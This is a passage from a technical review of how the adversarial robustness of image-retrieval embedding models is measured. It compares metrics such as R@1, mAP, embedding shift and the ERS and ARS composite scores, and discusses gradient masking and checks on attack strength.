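Suppose a model's embeddings had only two numbers each and were of length one, so that they lay on a circle and an angle gave each one's position. The query is at 0 degrees, and the image nearest to it by angle is also the nearest by distance. The table describes three such models. The last column gives the farthest an attack can move the query in either direction.

| Model | Positives | Negatives | Largest shift |
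|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 40° and −60° | 12° |
| B | 1° | 4° and −6° | 3° |
| C | 10° and −20° | 40° and −60° | 20° |

In model A, a negative outranks the positive only if the query moves past the point halfway between them. The two halfway points are at 25 and −25 degrees, so a shift of 12 degrees doesn't change the first result.

Model B is model A with every angle divided by ten, so the halfway points are at 2.5 and −2.5 degrees. The attack can move the query to 3 degrees, which is 2 degrees from the positive but only 1 degree from a negative, so the first result becomes wrong.

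Model C is model A with a second positive at −20 degrees. Once the query passes −5 degrees, this second positive ranks first, so the top result is still correct. A negative could rank first only if the query moved beyond 25 degrees or −40 degrees, and the attack can't move it that far.

| Measurement | A | B | C | Most robust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | 12° | 3° | 20° | B, A, C |
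| Attacked R@1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | A and C tie, then B |
| First image always the same | Yes | No | No | A, then B and C tie |

All three models have an R@1 of 100% on clean images, but each measurement ranks them differently under attack. Someone who chose the model with the smallest embedding shift would pick B, the only one that fails. Requiring the first retrieved image to stay the same would rule out both B and C, although C never returns a wrong product.

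Attacked R@1 gives the most sensible order here, but it also misses something. A and C tie at 100%, although the attack takes A's query about half of the way to the nearest halfway point and C's query 80% of the way. If a larger budget increased every shift by half, A's query would reach 18 degrees and survive, while C's would reach 30 degrees and fail. (The half-gap condition separates them too, since it guarantees A's result but not C's.)

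Musgrave and colleagues made a similar point about unmodified images. They drew three toy embedding spaces that all score nearly 100% on R@1, although one separates its classes visibly better than another.

### EST and ACT on Fashion-MNIST

The same disagreement appears in Zhou and colleagues' results for two defended Fashion-MNIST models, both small networks from 2021, attacked at 77/255.

| Measurement | EST | ACT | Better model |
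|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift under ES | 0.381 | 0.450 | EST |
| R@1 under ES | 57.2% | 58.5% | ACT, barely |
| R@1 under LTM | 22.4% | 66.2% | ACT |
| First image still in top four under GTT | 0.0% | 0.5% | Almost equal |
| Clean R@1 | 78.6% | 79.4% | ACT, barely |
| Clean mAP | 64.6% | 71.6% | ACT |

ACT lets the embeddings move farther than EST does, but its R@1 is slightly higher under ES, the attack that maximises this movement. Under LTM, an attack designed to rank negatives ahead of positives, ACT's R@1 is almost three times EST's. Reporting only R@1 under ES would make the two models look about equally robust, and reporting only the shift would make EST look better.

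Part of the explanation is probably that EST's embeddings lie closer together. In the TMA results, the average distance between random pairs is at most about 0.68 with EST and at least 0.78 with ACT. Even before an attack, EST's lists also contain more negatives near the top than ACT's. This warning sign shows up in clean mAP but not in clean R@1, because EST's first results are almost as accurate as ACT's.

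EST and ACT differ in several ways, so changing one setting of a single defence is a cleaner test. Zhou and colleagues trained EST on Fashion-MNIST with five different triplet-loss margins.

| Margin | Average shift | Clean mAP | R@1 under ES | R@1 under LTM | R@1 under GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.381 | 64.6 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.662 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.649 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
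| 0.8 | 0.434 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.565 | 57.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 37.9 |

Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the embedding shift by almost three quarters, yet R@1 improved under all three attacks. The best margin depends on the measurement. It is 0.2 by embedding shift or clean mAP, 0.4 by R@1 under ES, and 0.8 by R@1 under LTM or GTM. Against an attacker who can choose among the three attacks, 0.8 is the best margin, because its lowest R@1 is 53.5%, compared with 17.6% for the default margin of 0.2.

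### What averages leave out

R@1 under attack, averaged over several benchmarks, can be a poor guide to performance on any of them. Kira and colleagues report a mean of 22.8% at 4/255 for one place-recognition model trained with their defence, ARAFT. The model scored 50.1% on Pitts30k, a street-view benchmark, and 3.7% on Nordland, which includes strong seasonal changes. A robot's designer could learn little from the mean about how the model would perform in either setting.

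Averages can also make two models look interchangeable. At 2/255, the same ARAFT model and one with plain adversarial training averaged 46.1% and 46.4%. But ARAFT was significantly better on MSLS, another street-view benchmark, and significantly worse on Nordland. (Which model leads can also depend on the budget.)

Two models with equal scores on the same benchmark may fail on different queries. If each gets 50 of 100 queries right, they could succeed on the same 50 or have no successes in common. Kira and colleagues therefore compare models with McNemar's test, which uses only the queries that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Publishing the outcome for each query would let others make the same comparison.

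Some wrong answers also matter more than others. Croce and colleagues attacked a content filter whose pool contains safe, unsafe and borderline images. Under attack, a robust CLIP model trained with FARE still recognised 75.0% of unsafe images but only 50.6% of safe ones. The average, 62.8%, does not distinguish between letting an unsafe image through and blocking a harmless one.

The 75.0% accuracy also doesn't show how the FARE model labelled the remaining unsafe pictures. It labelled 18.6% of all the unsafe pictures safe and 6.4% borderline. A second robust CLIP model, trained with a different method and then tuned on human judgements of similarity, recognised only 65.6%, but it labelled just 4.8% safe and 29.6% borderline. If moderators check every borderline picture, the second model is the safer filter despite its lower accuracy. But it would give moderators more to check, because it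 also labels 18.0% of unmodified unsafe pictures borderline, compared with 6.6% for the FARE model.

### Reading the measurements together

Disagreements between the measurements can help an evaluator find out why a model failed or survived. The table lists four common patterns.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift, large recall loss | Embeddings lie close together, or the attack heads straight for a negative | Distances between unrelated images, and each query's shift divided by half its gap |
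| Large shift, little recall loss | Negatives are far away, or the attack moved in a harmless direction | R@1 under an attack aimed at negatives, at the same budget |
| Changed list, recall kept | Correct images replaced one another, or errors entered below first place | mAP@R on the same attacked images |
| Recall kept under one attack only | The defence was trained on that attack, or the attack was badly suited to the defence | Other objectives, other optimisers, and an attacker who knows the defence |

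De Silva and colleagues found that adversarial changes caused more retrieval failures in OpenCLIP than in Amazon's Titan, although OpenCLIP's embeddings stayed more similar to the originals. The direction in which the embeddings moved may explain this, as they argue. The models may also space their embeddings differently, so that a cosine similarity of 0.94 is a small change in one model and a large change in the other. Measuring the typical similarity between unrelated images in each model would show whether spacing explains part of the result.

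The second and fourth patterns can come from the same weakness. Suppose model A's negative at −60 degrees were at −80 instead, and the attack could shift the query by 30 degrees. If the query moved to −30 degrees, the positive would still be nearest, 40 degrees away compared with 50 for that negative. If it moved to 30 degrees, the other negative would be nearest. Both directions give the same shift, so an attack that only maximises the shift could move the query to −30 degrees and miss the failure.

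An attack can also miss a failure because of how it searches. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested ways of processing an image before it reaches DINOv2. They ran three attacks on Revisited Oxford, a retrieval benchmark. All three had the same objective, to make the attacked embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original, and each had 50 steps and a budget of 3/255. The table gives mAP in per cent.

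| Processing | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Mirror the image | 85.5 | 82.0 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| JPEG compression | 84.6 | 82.7 | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 82.1 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 75.0 |

MI-FGSM carries over part of its direction from earlier steps, and SIA averages the gradients from several randomly transformed copies of the image. The changes these attacks make therefore depend less on the exact arrangement of pixels. The three kinds of processing perform almost equally well against PGD, with blur last, but only blur keeps most of the model's accuracy against SIA.

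None of these attacks takes the processing into account. An attacker who knew that the system mirrors each image could attack the mirrored image and flip the result back, which should work about as well as attacking the undefended model. The 82.0% under PGD is therefore not evidence of white-box robustness. Blur would need a similar test, in which the attack computes its gradients through the blur.

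### When one number is enough

Attacked R@1 measures the harm directly if the threat is fixed and the system uses only the first result, as the nearest-neighbour content filter does. In that case, a large embedding shift or a changed result list matters only if it makes the first result wrong.

In *RetrievalGuard*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) call R@1 the most important metric and design a retrieval method around it. The method smooths the model's output to limit how much a change to the image can alter it. This makes it possible to calculate how large a change the result is certain to withstand. The calculated limit is on the overall size of the change, not the largest change to any one pixel value, so it isn't directly comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

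Choosing one metric before the experiment also makes selective reporting harder. A researcher who chose the metric after testing the five EST margins could present 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 as the best setting.

Even under a fixed threat model, the attacker can still choose an objective. The number to report is therefore the share of queries on which every attack in the evaluation fails.

R@1 is less dependable than mAP@R for choosing among saved versions of a model during training. Musgrave and colleagues found that R@1 fluctuated more from one check to the next (the correlation between successive scores was 0.73, against 0.81 for mAP@R). They used unmodified images, so the difference may not be the same under attack.

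Kira and colleagues choose their models by attacked R@1, within a limit on lost clean accuracy, and also check for collapse. At each check, they find the ten nearest neighbours of 256 fixed images with the new model and with the original, and they stop training if the average overlap falls below 15%. This threshold allows large changes in the neighbours, so the check is a weak test of the quality of the remaining list.

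## Can the measurements be combined into one robustness score?

Two published scores, the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS) and the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS), average the results of many attacks into one number. Neither is reliable enough for choosing a model. On CUB, one model can score higher than another on both despite having lower R@1 on clean images and under each of three attacks. Evaluators should report the separate results, especially clean R@1 and the lowest R@1 under attack, and treat any average as a summary of them.

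The examples below come from small networks of 2021 to 2024 and only show how the scores behave.

### How ERS works

Zhou and colleagues proposed ERS because the operator of a retrieval system can't know which attack the system will face. The score covers nine attacks but has ten components, because one attack, ES, produces two results (the embedding shift and R@1). ERS converts each result z to a scale on which 100 is best, then takes the plain average. The table shows the calculation for the ACT-trained CUB model at 8/255.

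| Attack | Result z | ACT on CUB | Conversion | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | Rank percentile of the image it raises | 15.5 | 2z | 31.0 |
| CA− | Rank percentile of the image it lowers | 37.7 | 100 − z | 62.3 |
| QA+ | Rank percentile of the image it raises | 15.1 | 2z | 30.2 |
| QA− | Rank percentile of the image it lowers | 32.2 | 100 − z | 67.8 |
| TMA | Cosine similarity to a random target | 0.472 | 100(1 − z) | 52.8 |
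| ES | Embedding shift | 0.821 | 100(1 − z/2) | 59.0 |
| ES | R@1 | 11.1 | z | 11.1 |
| LTM | R@1 | 9.4 | z | 9.4 |
| GTM | R@1 | 14.9 | z | 14.9 |
| GTT | Share of first images still in the top four | 1.0 | z | 1.0 |

CA+ and QA+ start at about 50%, so doubling the result gives 100 if the attack does nothing.

The ten components average 33.9. The last four, which measure recall or whether the first image stays near the top, average only 9.1, while the other six average 50.5. A score of 33.9 would therefore greatly overstate this model's robustness for a shopper who uses the first result.

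The conversions also imply exchange rates between unlike quantities. One ERS point corresponds to 10 points of R@1 under one attack, a change of 0.20 in the embedding shift, or 5 percentile points under CA+. In the CUB gallery, 5 percentile points is about 300 places. A defence that left the attacked image in 1,214th place instead of 918th would raise ERS as much as one that kept a correct first result for an extra 10% of queries under LTM, though few users would consider these improvements equally valuable.

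Percentage changes in ERS are even harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that ACT improves on EST by between 60% and 540%. The 540% figure is a rise from 5.3 to 33.9 on CUB, and it is so large mainly because EST scored close to zero. On the same benchmark, R@1 under ES rose from 1.4% to 11.1%.

### How ARS works

Tian and colleagues proposed ARS together with their CA-TRIDE defence. It compares the change an attack achieved with the change it was meant to achieve:

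resistance = 1 − (result − start) / (goal − start).

Under CA+, the image starts at about 50% and the goal is 0%. With ACT on CUB it reached 15.5%, so the attack covered 34.5 of the 50 points, or 69%, and the resistance is 31%. For the attacks that lower recall, the start is clean R@1 and the goal is zero, so the resistance is attacked R@1 divided by clean R@1. Under ES, that is 11.1 / 27.5, or about 40%. ARS averages eight components, leaving out TMA and the embedding shift.

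The paper's appendix gives a different formula for all four ranking attacks (CA+, CA−, QA+ and QA−):

1 − |start − result| / start.

The appendix formula works for CA+ and QA+, whose goal is zero, but not for attacks that lower an image's rank. Under CA−, the image starts at about 1% and ends at 37.7%, so the appendix formula gives roughly −3,570%. The general definition gives 1 − 36.7/99, or 62.9%, which matches the published results table. The appendix formula is probably a slip, so reimplementations of ARS should use the general definition.

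Each ERS conversion is the ARS formula with an assumed starting value instead of a measured one.

| Component | Start that ERS assumes | Attacker's goal | Actual start on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA+, QA+ | 50% | 0% | About 50% |
| CA−, QA− | 0% | 100% | About 1% |
| TMA | 0 | 1 | About 0.96 for CA-TRIDE (rough calculation below) |
| Embedding shift | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R@1 under ES, LTM, GTM | 100% | 0% | 27.5% for ACT, 34.9% for HM and CA-TRIDE |
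| GTT | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The assumed starts are badly wrong for TMA and R@1, and roughly right for everything else.

### Three defences under both scores

The next table gives the components for ACT, HM and CA-TRIDE on CUB.

| Component | ERS: ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE | ARS: ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | 31.0 | 31.0 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 32.6 |
| CA− | 62.3 | 62.3 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
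| QA+ | 30.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 |
| QA− | 67.8 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 79.2 |
| TMA | 52.8 | 24.7 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Embedding shift | 59.0 | 74.7 | 92 | – | – | – |
| R@1 under ES | 11.1 | 17.9 | 21.6 | 40.3 | 51.3 | 61.9 |
| R@1 under LTM | 9.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 34.2 | 47.9 | 59.0 |
| R@1 under GTM | 14.9 | 27.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 64.8 |
| GTT | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
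| Published score | 33.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 51.6 |

The defences rank in the same order under both scores, but CA-TRIDE leads ACT by 4.7 points under ERS and by 11.3 under ARS. The lead is larger under ARS partly because ARS omits TMA and the embedding shift. Without those two components, the ERS averages would be 28.5, 32.6 and 36.6, and the lead would be about 8 points. The rest of the difference comes from ARS dividing attacked R@1 by clean R@1.

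TMA and the embedding shift move ERS in opposite directions. CA-TRIDE's embeddings lie closer together than ACT's, which makes the shift look better and the similarity to a random target look worse. Compared with ACT, the difference in shift adds 3.3 points to CA-TRIDE's ERS and the difference in similarity subtracts 5.0. Neither change is good evidence of how well the model resists attacks.

### Why TMA contradicts the other attacks

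Tian and colleagues object to ERS partly because TMA is its only attack based on cosine similarity, while the models train with Euclidean distance. They also point out that TMA's results conflict with those of the other attacks. Under TMA, similarity to the target rises from 0.47 for ACT to 0.75 for HM and 0.97 for CA-TRIDE, which looks like falling robustness, while most other results improve.

The contradiction is real, but the choice of distance is a weak explanation for it, because both distances rank embeddings of length one in the same order.

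Euclidean training doesn't seem to explain why TMA contradicts the other attacks, because the contradiction doesn't appear in the EST models that Zhou and colleagues trained the same way on Fashion-MNIST. Raising the triplet-loss margin from 0.2 to 0.8 greatly improved R@1 under GTM and lowered the similarity under TMA from 0.955 to 0.232, and both changes indicate a more robust model.

A better explanation is that the models start from different similarities. In the CA-TRIDE model for CUB, the average distance between classes is 0.287, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.959 before any attack, so a final value of 0.97 is a small gain. Applying the ARS formula to TMA gives a resistance of about 73%, while the ERS component is 3. The table shows the same calculation for all three benchmarks.

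| CA-TRIDE model | Estimated start | After TMA | ERS component | Resistance by the ARS formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.96 | 0.97 | 3 | About 73% |
| CARS | 0.95 | 0.96 | 4 | About 76% |
| SOP | 0.78 | 0.80 | 20 | About 91% |

This calculation is rough because it uses an average distance in place of each pair's similarity, and because the published TMA results have only two decimals. From rounding alone, the CUB figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 85%. The tables also don't give the starting similarity for ACT or HM, so we can't tell which of the three defences resists TMA best.

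Zhou and Patel had already interpreted high similarity under TMA as a sign that a model is closer to collapse. On SOP, adding a loss term to HM raised the similarity from 0.466 to 0.606. That increase alone would have lowered the ERS by 1.4 points, but the ERS fell only from 61.8 to 61.6. They suggest that the TMA result can cancel gains against other attacks.

Dropping TMA was unnecessary, because an evaluator can measure the similarity before the attack as well and apply the same formula as for the other components.

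### How much do starting values matter?

Tian and colleagues also object that ERS uses results after an attack without considering where each model started. In their example, CA+, the average starting rank might be 49% or 51% instead of exactly 50%. This difference hardly matters. For CA-TRIDE on CUB, using the measured starting ranks changes the CA+ component from 33.4 to 32.6.

The objection is much stronger for R@1. The ACT model's clean R@1 on CUB is 27.5%, so even if every attack failed, three of its ten ERS components could hardly exceed 27.5 and its ERS would be at most about 78. On SOP, HM kept 81% to 85% of its R@1 under the three recall attacks, but the corresponding ERS components are only 38 to 40 because its clean R@1 was 46.8%. ERS therefore combines the damage from attacks with the errors the model makes without them.

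Dividing by clean R@1 separates the two, but it also removes information that users need. Suppose an attack lowers one model's R@1 from 80% to 40% and another's from 20% to 12%. The second model has higher resistance, 60% against 50%, but under attack the first still returns a correct top result more than three times as often. ARS is reasonable for comparing what share of their performance models keep, provided clean R@1 appears next to it.

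### When a poor model scores well

The same problem appears in results from Zhou and Patel. The table compares CA-TRIDE with three versions of HM on CUB. The ARS values for HM are calculated from the published components, with starting ranks of 50% and 1%.

| Model | Clean R@1 | Under ES | Under LTM | Under GTM | ERS | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.6 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
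| HM, random triplets | 25.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 21.1 | 40.2 | About 53 |
| HM, moderately hard triplets | 38.4 | 13.3 | 11.2 | 25.8 | 29.6 | About 35 |
| HM, harder triplets (collapsed) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 29.7 | About 77 |

The HM model with random triplets has a lower R@1 than CA-TRIDE in every column, but it scores higher on both ERS and ARS. Its advantage under ERS comes mainly from TMA, where its embeddings start farther apart, and from CA+. Under ARS, its lower clean R@1 also helps, because an R@1 of 21.1% under GTM counts as 82% resistance. Zhou and Patel left HM models trained on random triplets out of their final comparison because clean R@1 had fallen too far. They were right to exclude these models, although ERS alone gave no reason to do so.

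The models in the last two rows differ only in how hard the attack made their training triplets, yet the collapsed model's ERS is 0.1 points higher than the working model's. A third of the collapsed model's score comes from its embedding shift of zero.

ARS does even worse here. The collapsed model's R@1 happens to rise from 0.8% to 1.2% under two of the attacks, which gives it a resistance of 150% against each. Capping every component at 100% would lower its ARS to about 62, which is still the highest in the table.

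Tian and colleagues were right to leave the embedding shift out of the average, but they also removed a useful diagnostic. A shift of 0.000 and a similarity of 1.000 to random targets would together reveal this collapse. Evaluators can keep both results in the table without averaging them. They should also not score a model whose clean R@1 is close to chance.

### Counting similar attacks more than once

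A plain average gives every component the same weight, even when several measure nearly the same thing. CA+ and QA+ mirror each other, and their components for ACT on CUB are nearly equal, at 31.0 and 30.2. The four ranking attacks make up 40% of ERS and 50% of ARS, but nobody chose those percentages to reflect the attacks' share of the harm.

Which defence scores higher can depend on how the components of a combined score are weighted. Tian and colleagues trained one model on CUB by attacking only the anchors and another by attacking only the positives and negatives. The table groups the two models' ARS components by type.

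| Images attacked in training | Ranking attacks (average of 4) | Recall attacks (average of 3) | GTT | ARS | ARS with equal weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 48.3 | 61.4 | 5.1 | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| Positives and negatives | 56.3 | 53.2 | 3.1 | 48.5 | 37.5 |

The second model scores higher under the published ARS weighting, but the first scores higher if ranking attacks, recall attacks and GTT each count for a third. Neither weighting is correct for every system. The second model is the better choice for a shop worried about sellers who manipulate their product pictures, and the first is better for a robot that acts on its first match. That choice is easy to make from the separate averages, but the overall scores differ by less than a point.

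A combined score can at least have explicit weights. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), which studies sound recordings instead of images, uses the Total Adversarial Robustness Score for targeted attacks on embeddings. It combines a score for lost accuracy with a score for how closely the attacked embedding approaches the target, and a parameter sets their relative importance. Unlike ARS, it includes a measure of how the embedding moves. Researchers still have to choose how much that movement should count, but readers can see the choice and test another value.

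### Average or worst case?

An average suits a system that faces each kind of attack about equally often. An attacker who can choose will use whichever attack works best, and the average can understate how well it works. Zhou and colleagues trained models with ACT on Fashion-MNIST, using several margins. The models with margins of 0.4 and 0.6 had almost identical ERS, at 68.7 and 68.6, but their lowest R@1 under ES, LTM and GTM was 59.0% and 52.7% respectively. ES was the most damaging of the three attacks for both models, and an attacker who knew this would do noticeably more harm to the second.

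Averages also depend on how many weak attacks an evaluator includes. If someone added an eleventh attack that had no effect and scored 100, ACT's ERS on CUB would rise from 33.9 to about 40. The model would be no more robust, and its lowest R@1 under attack would still be 9.4%.

Taking the lowest of all ten components would not work either, because GTT is close to zero for most of these models, even the ACT model for MNIST, whose R@1 holds up well. The worst case is more informative within one kind of outcome, such as R@1 for a system that uses only the first result, or the rank under CA+ for a shop concerned about sellers pushing their own products up the results.

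For the three defences in the main comparison, the lowest attacked R@1 supports the same order as the published scores.

| Lowest R@1 under ES, LTM and GTM | ACT | HM | CA-TRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| CARS | 15.3 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| SOP | 21.2 | 37.9 | 39.8 |

CA-TRIDE's lead therefore depends on the attack but not on the flaws of either average. Under GTM, HM has a higher R@1 than CA-TRIDE on both CUB and CARS. The share of queries whose top result stays correct under all three attacks could be lower than any of these figures.

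### Work from 2025 and 2026

Neither ERS nor ARS appears to have become a standard since 2024. Kira and colleagues build on the same line of defences, but all their attacks maximise a single rank score, so neither average can be calculated from their results. They compare clean and attacked R@1 directly.

Kira and colleagues note that ACT, HM and CA-TRIDE lose about 15 to 26 points of clean R@1 on CUB and SOP, and criticise these earlier defences for setting no limit on the loss. The same criticism applies to ERS and ARS, since neither includes clean R@1 as a component. ERS reflects the loss only indirectly, through its three recall components, and ARS divides it out. Kira and colleagues set a separate limit on lost clean accuracy, which prevents a high robustness score from compensating for poor ordinary performance.

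Ke also notes that earlier work on the robustness of these embeddings neglected systems that sort images into clusters. ERS and ARS don't cover clustering either. The published tables include a clustering measure, normalised mutual information, but only for clean images, and none of the attacks in either score is designed to disrupt the clusters. A high score is therefore not evidence that a shop could safely use the embeddings to group duplicate listings.

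## How can an evaluator tell that the attacks were strong enough?

An attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the budget or because the attack missed it, so R@1 under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case R@1. Running more attacks can't prove that this bound is tight, but the bound is more likely to be tight if extra steps, new starting points, other objectives and gradient-free searches all fail to lower it. A certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee, gives a lower bound on worst-case R@1, but the certificates for image retrieval cover only very small changes.

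### Gradient masking

A model has masked gradients when harmful input changes exist but its gradients don't lead an attacker to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classification defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

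The table gives the causes they found, with an example of how each could arise in a retrieval system.

| Cause | Possible example in retrieval | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step has no useful gradient | JPEG compression of the query | Run the real step, but compute the gradient as if it had changed nothing |
| The model behaves randomly | Random cropping before the encoder | Average the gradient over many random draws |
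| The gradient vanishes or explodes in a very long computation | Repeated clean-up of the query image | Search over different variables that bypass the long computation |

The JPEG defence in *Dithering Defense* still needs a test of this kind.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues drew up a checklist based on such failures. Its central item is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, because researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers read the paper and code for each of thirteen defences, looked for reasons the defence might still fail and designed attacks to exploit them.

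Croce and Hein (2020) automated part of this work in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers. For all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10%. AutoAttack works on class scores, so it must be adapted to attack an embedding.

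*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes masking in a newer defence, whose gradients look meaningful to people but which has very little robustness.

### Traps in retrieval attacks

Some retrieval attacks fail because of how the evaluator set them up, even on an undefended model. For example, PGD can get stuck at its starting point if it maximises the squared embedding shift from the clean image or a ranking loss with a cut-off at zero. A slightly randomised start solves the first problem but usually not the second, because a small random change leaves a securely ranked query on the flat part of the loss. Counting the images that the attack left at their starting point would reveal either mistake.

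An image's embedding may also depend on the other images the system processes with it. SuperVLAD, one of the two place-recognition models that Kira and colleagues attacked, has a component that lets all the images in a batch influence one another, so the same altered query could succeed in one batch and fail in another. To avoid this, the researchers encoded every query and gallery image alone during attacks and tests. An evaluator can quickly check a model for this dependence by encoding one image in two different batches and comparing the results.

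An attack can be several times weaker than it seems if its budget is applied in the wrong units. Before an image enters the network, software usually rescales its pixel values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The standard deviation here is 0.224 to 0.229, depending on the colour channel. Kira and colleagues apply a budget of 0.0685 to the rescaled values and convert it back to the original units for reporting, which gives 0.0685 × 0.229 = 0.0157, or 4/255. Applying 4/255 directly to the rescaled values would test a budget of only about 0.9/255 in the original units.

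The last mistake is to judge success by the attack's own objective instead of by ranking the full gallery. The rank score of Kira and colleagues covers only five negatives, so it can miss successful attacks. It can't count a failed attack as a success, because R@1 has failed once one of the five ranks above every positive. Kira and colleagues rank the full gallery only for the image with the highest score. Ranking it after every step might reveal a few more R@1 failures, because a step with a lower score could have put a different negative first.

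### Checks on a place-recognition defence

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. The table compares them with the published checks on ARAFT, the defence Kira and colleagues developed.

| Warning sign | Result for ARAFT on SuperVLAD |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | No test |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | No test |
| Random changes succeed where gradients fail | No test |
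| A very large budget doesn't bring complete success | R@1 fell to 0.00 at about 32/255 |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | Attacked R@1 never rose with the budget |

The large-budget check works in retrieval because an attacker with an unlimited budget can turn the query into an exact copy of a negative from the gallery. R@1 must therefore fall to zero for any model, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. The discreet version of QA− on CARS would have failed the check on increasing budgets, since it moved its target less at 8/255 than at 2/255.

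Kira and colleagues also tested whether their attacks had run long enough. At 4/255, PGD with 20 steps and APGD with 100 steps gave R@1 values within 0.4 points of each other on every benchmark. APGD, which comes from AutoAttack, is PGD with momentum and a step size that shrinks when progress stalls, but the version here omits the momentum. On MSLS, neither 500 steps nor three restarts changed R@1.

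These results make it unlikely that the attack stopped too early, but they don't make up for the missing gradient-free and transfer attacks. Kira and colleagues ran the masking checks only on SuperVLAD, so the evidence for their second model, BoQ, is weaker.

A model could pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that add random noise to the network. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist.

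### When two attacks agree

The agreement between PGD and APGD is some evidence that the attacks were strong enough, because running PGD alone can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, ran both attacks on a defended CLIP encoder, with the same objective of making the attacked embedding as dissimilar as possible from the clean one. Their budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. At a budget of 4, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings stayed above 0.5 for 98.8% of images under PGD but for only 58.2% under APGD. At a budget of 8, the figures were 79.8% and 5.4%.

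But PGD and APGD can also agree because they share a poor objective. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers with several methods, including a new one of the same name. The table shows success rates against one adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a limit on either the change to each pixel value (8/255) or the overall change (1.0).

| Attack | Limit on each pixel value | Limit on overall change |
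|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.9% | 57.4% |
| APGD | 47.7% | 57.9% |
| C&W | 50.6% | 45.8% |
| SDM | 52.9% | 65.8% |

PGD and APGD are within a point of each other in both columns, yet SDM finds 5 to 8 points more failures than APGD. Liu and colleagues explain the difference with an example. One attack lowered the probability of the correct class to 30%, but the next most likely class had only 20%, so the classifier was still right. Another attack left the correct class at 35% but raised a wrong one to 57%, so the classifier was wrong. PGD's usual loss rates the first attack higher because it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

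A retrieval attack can similarly push a query far from its nearest positive without bringing it near any negative, as ES sometimes does. The rank score of Kira and colleagues avoids this fault because it compares the two distances directly. But a good objective can still be hard to optimise. C&W also compares the correct class with the best wrong one, but it beats PGD in one column and clearly loses in the other. Liu and colleagues think that maximising such a difference directly tends to get stuck, so SDM first lowers the score of the correct class and then focuses on raising that of a wrong class. A retrieval attack could likewise start with ES and finish with the rank score.

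Croce and Hein's results also suggest that varying the loss deserves at least as much effort as adding steps. Across 43 classifiers, replacing their best PGD setting with APGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, and changing APGD's loss lowered it by another 5.5 points.

### When the gradients can't be trusted

Some systems include abrupt steps, such as rounding an embedding to a short code, that make gradients unreliable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) evaluates a classifier with this problem. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class centre, but the centres depend partly on the predicted classes of the other images in the batch, so a tiny change can move them suddenly. Wang attacked two smoother stand-ins for the model and tested the resulting images on the real one. Wang also ran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, on the real model, and reports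 the lowest accuracy from any attack.

The same procedure would suit a retrieval system with steps that are hard to differentiate, but it leaves some doubt. Wang reports gains of 0.4 to 5.6 points over the original classifiers. An attack through stand-ins could be a few points weaker than a direct attack on an ordinary model, which might explain the smaller gains.

Random noise is a much weaker test than a gradient-free search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find it.

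*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack. The evaluator modifies the classifier so that a harmful change to the input certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds one. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak.

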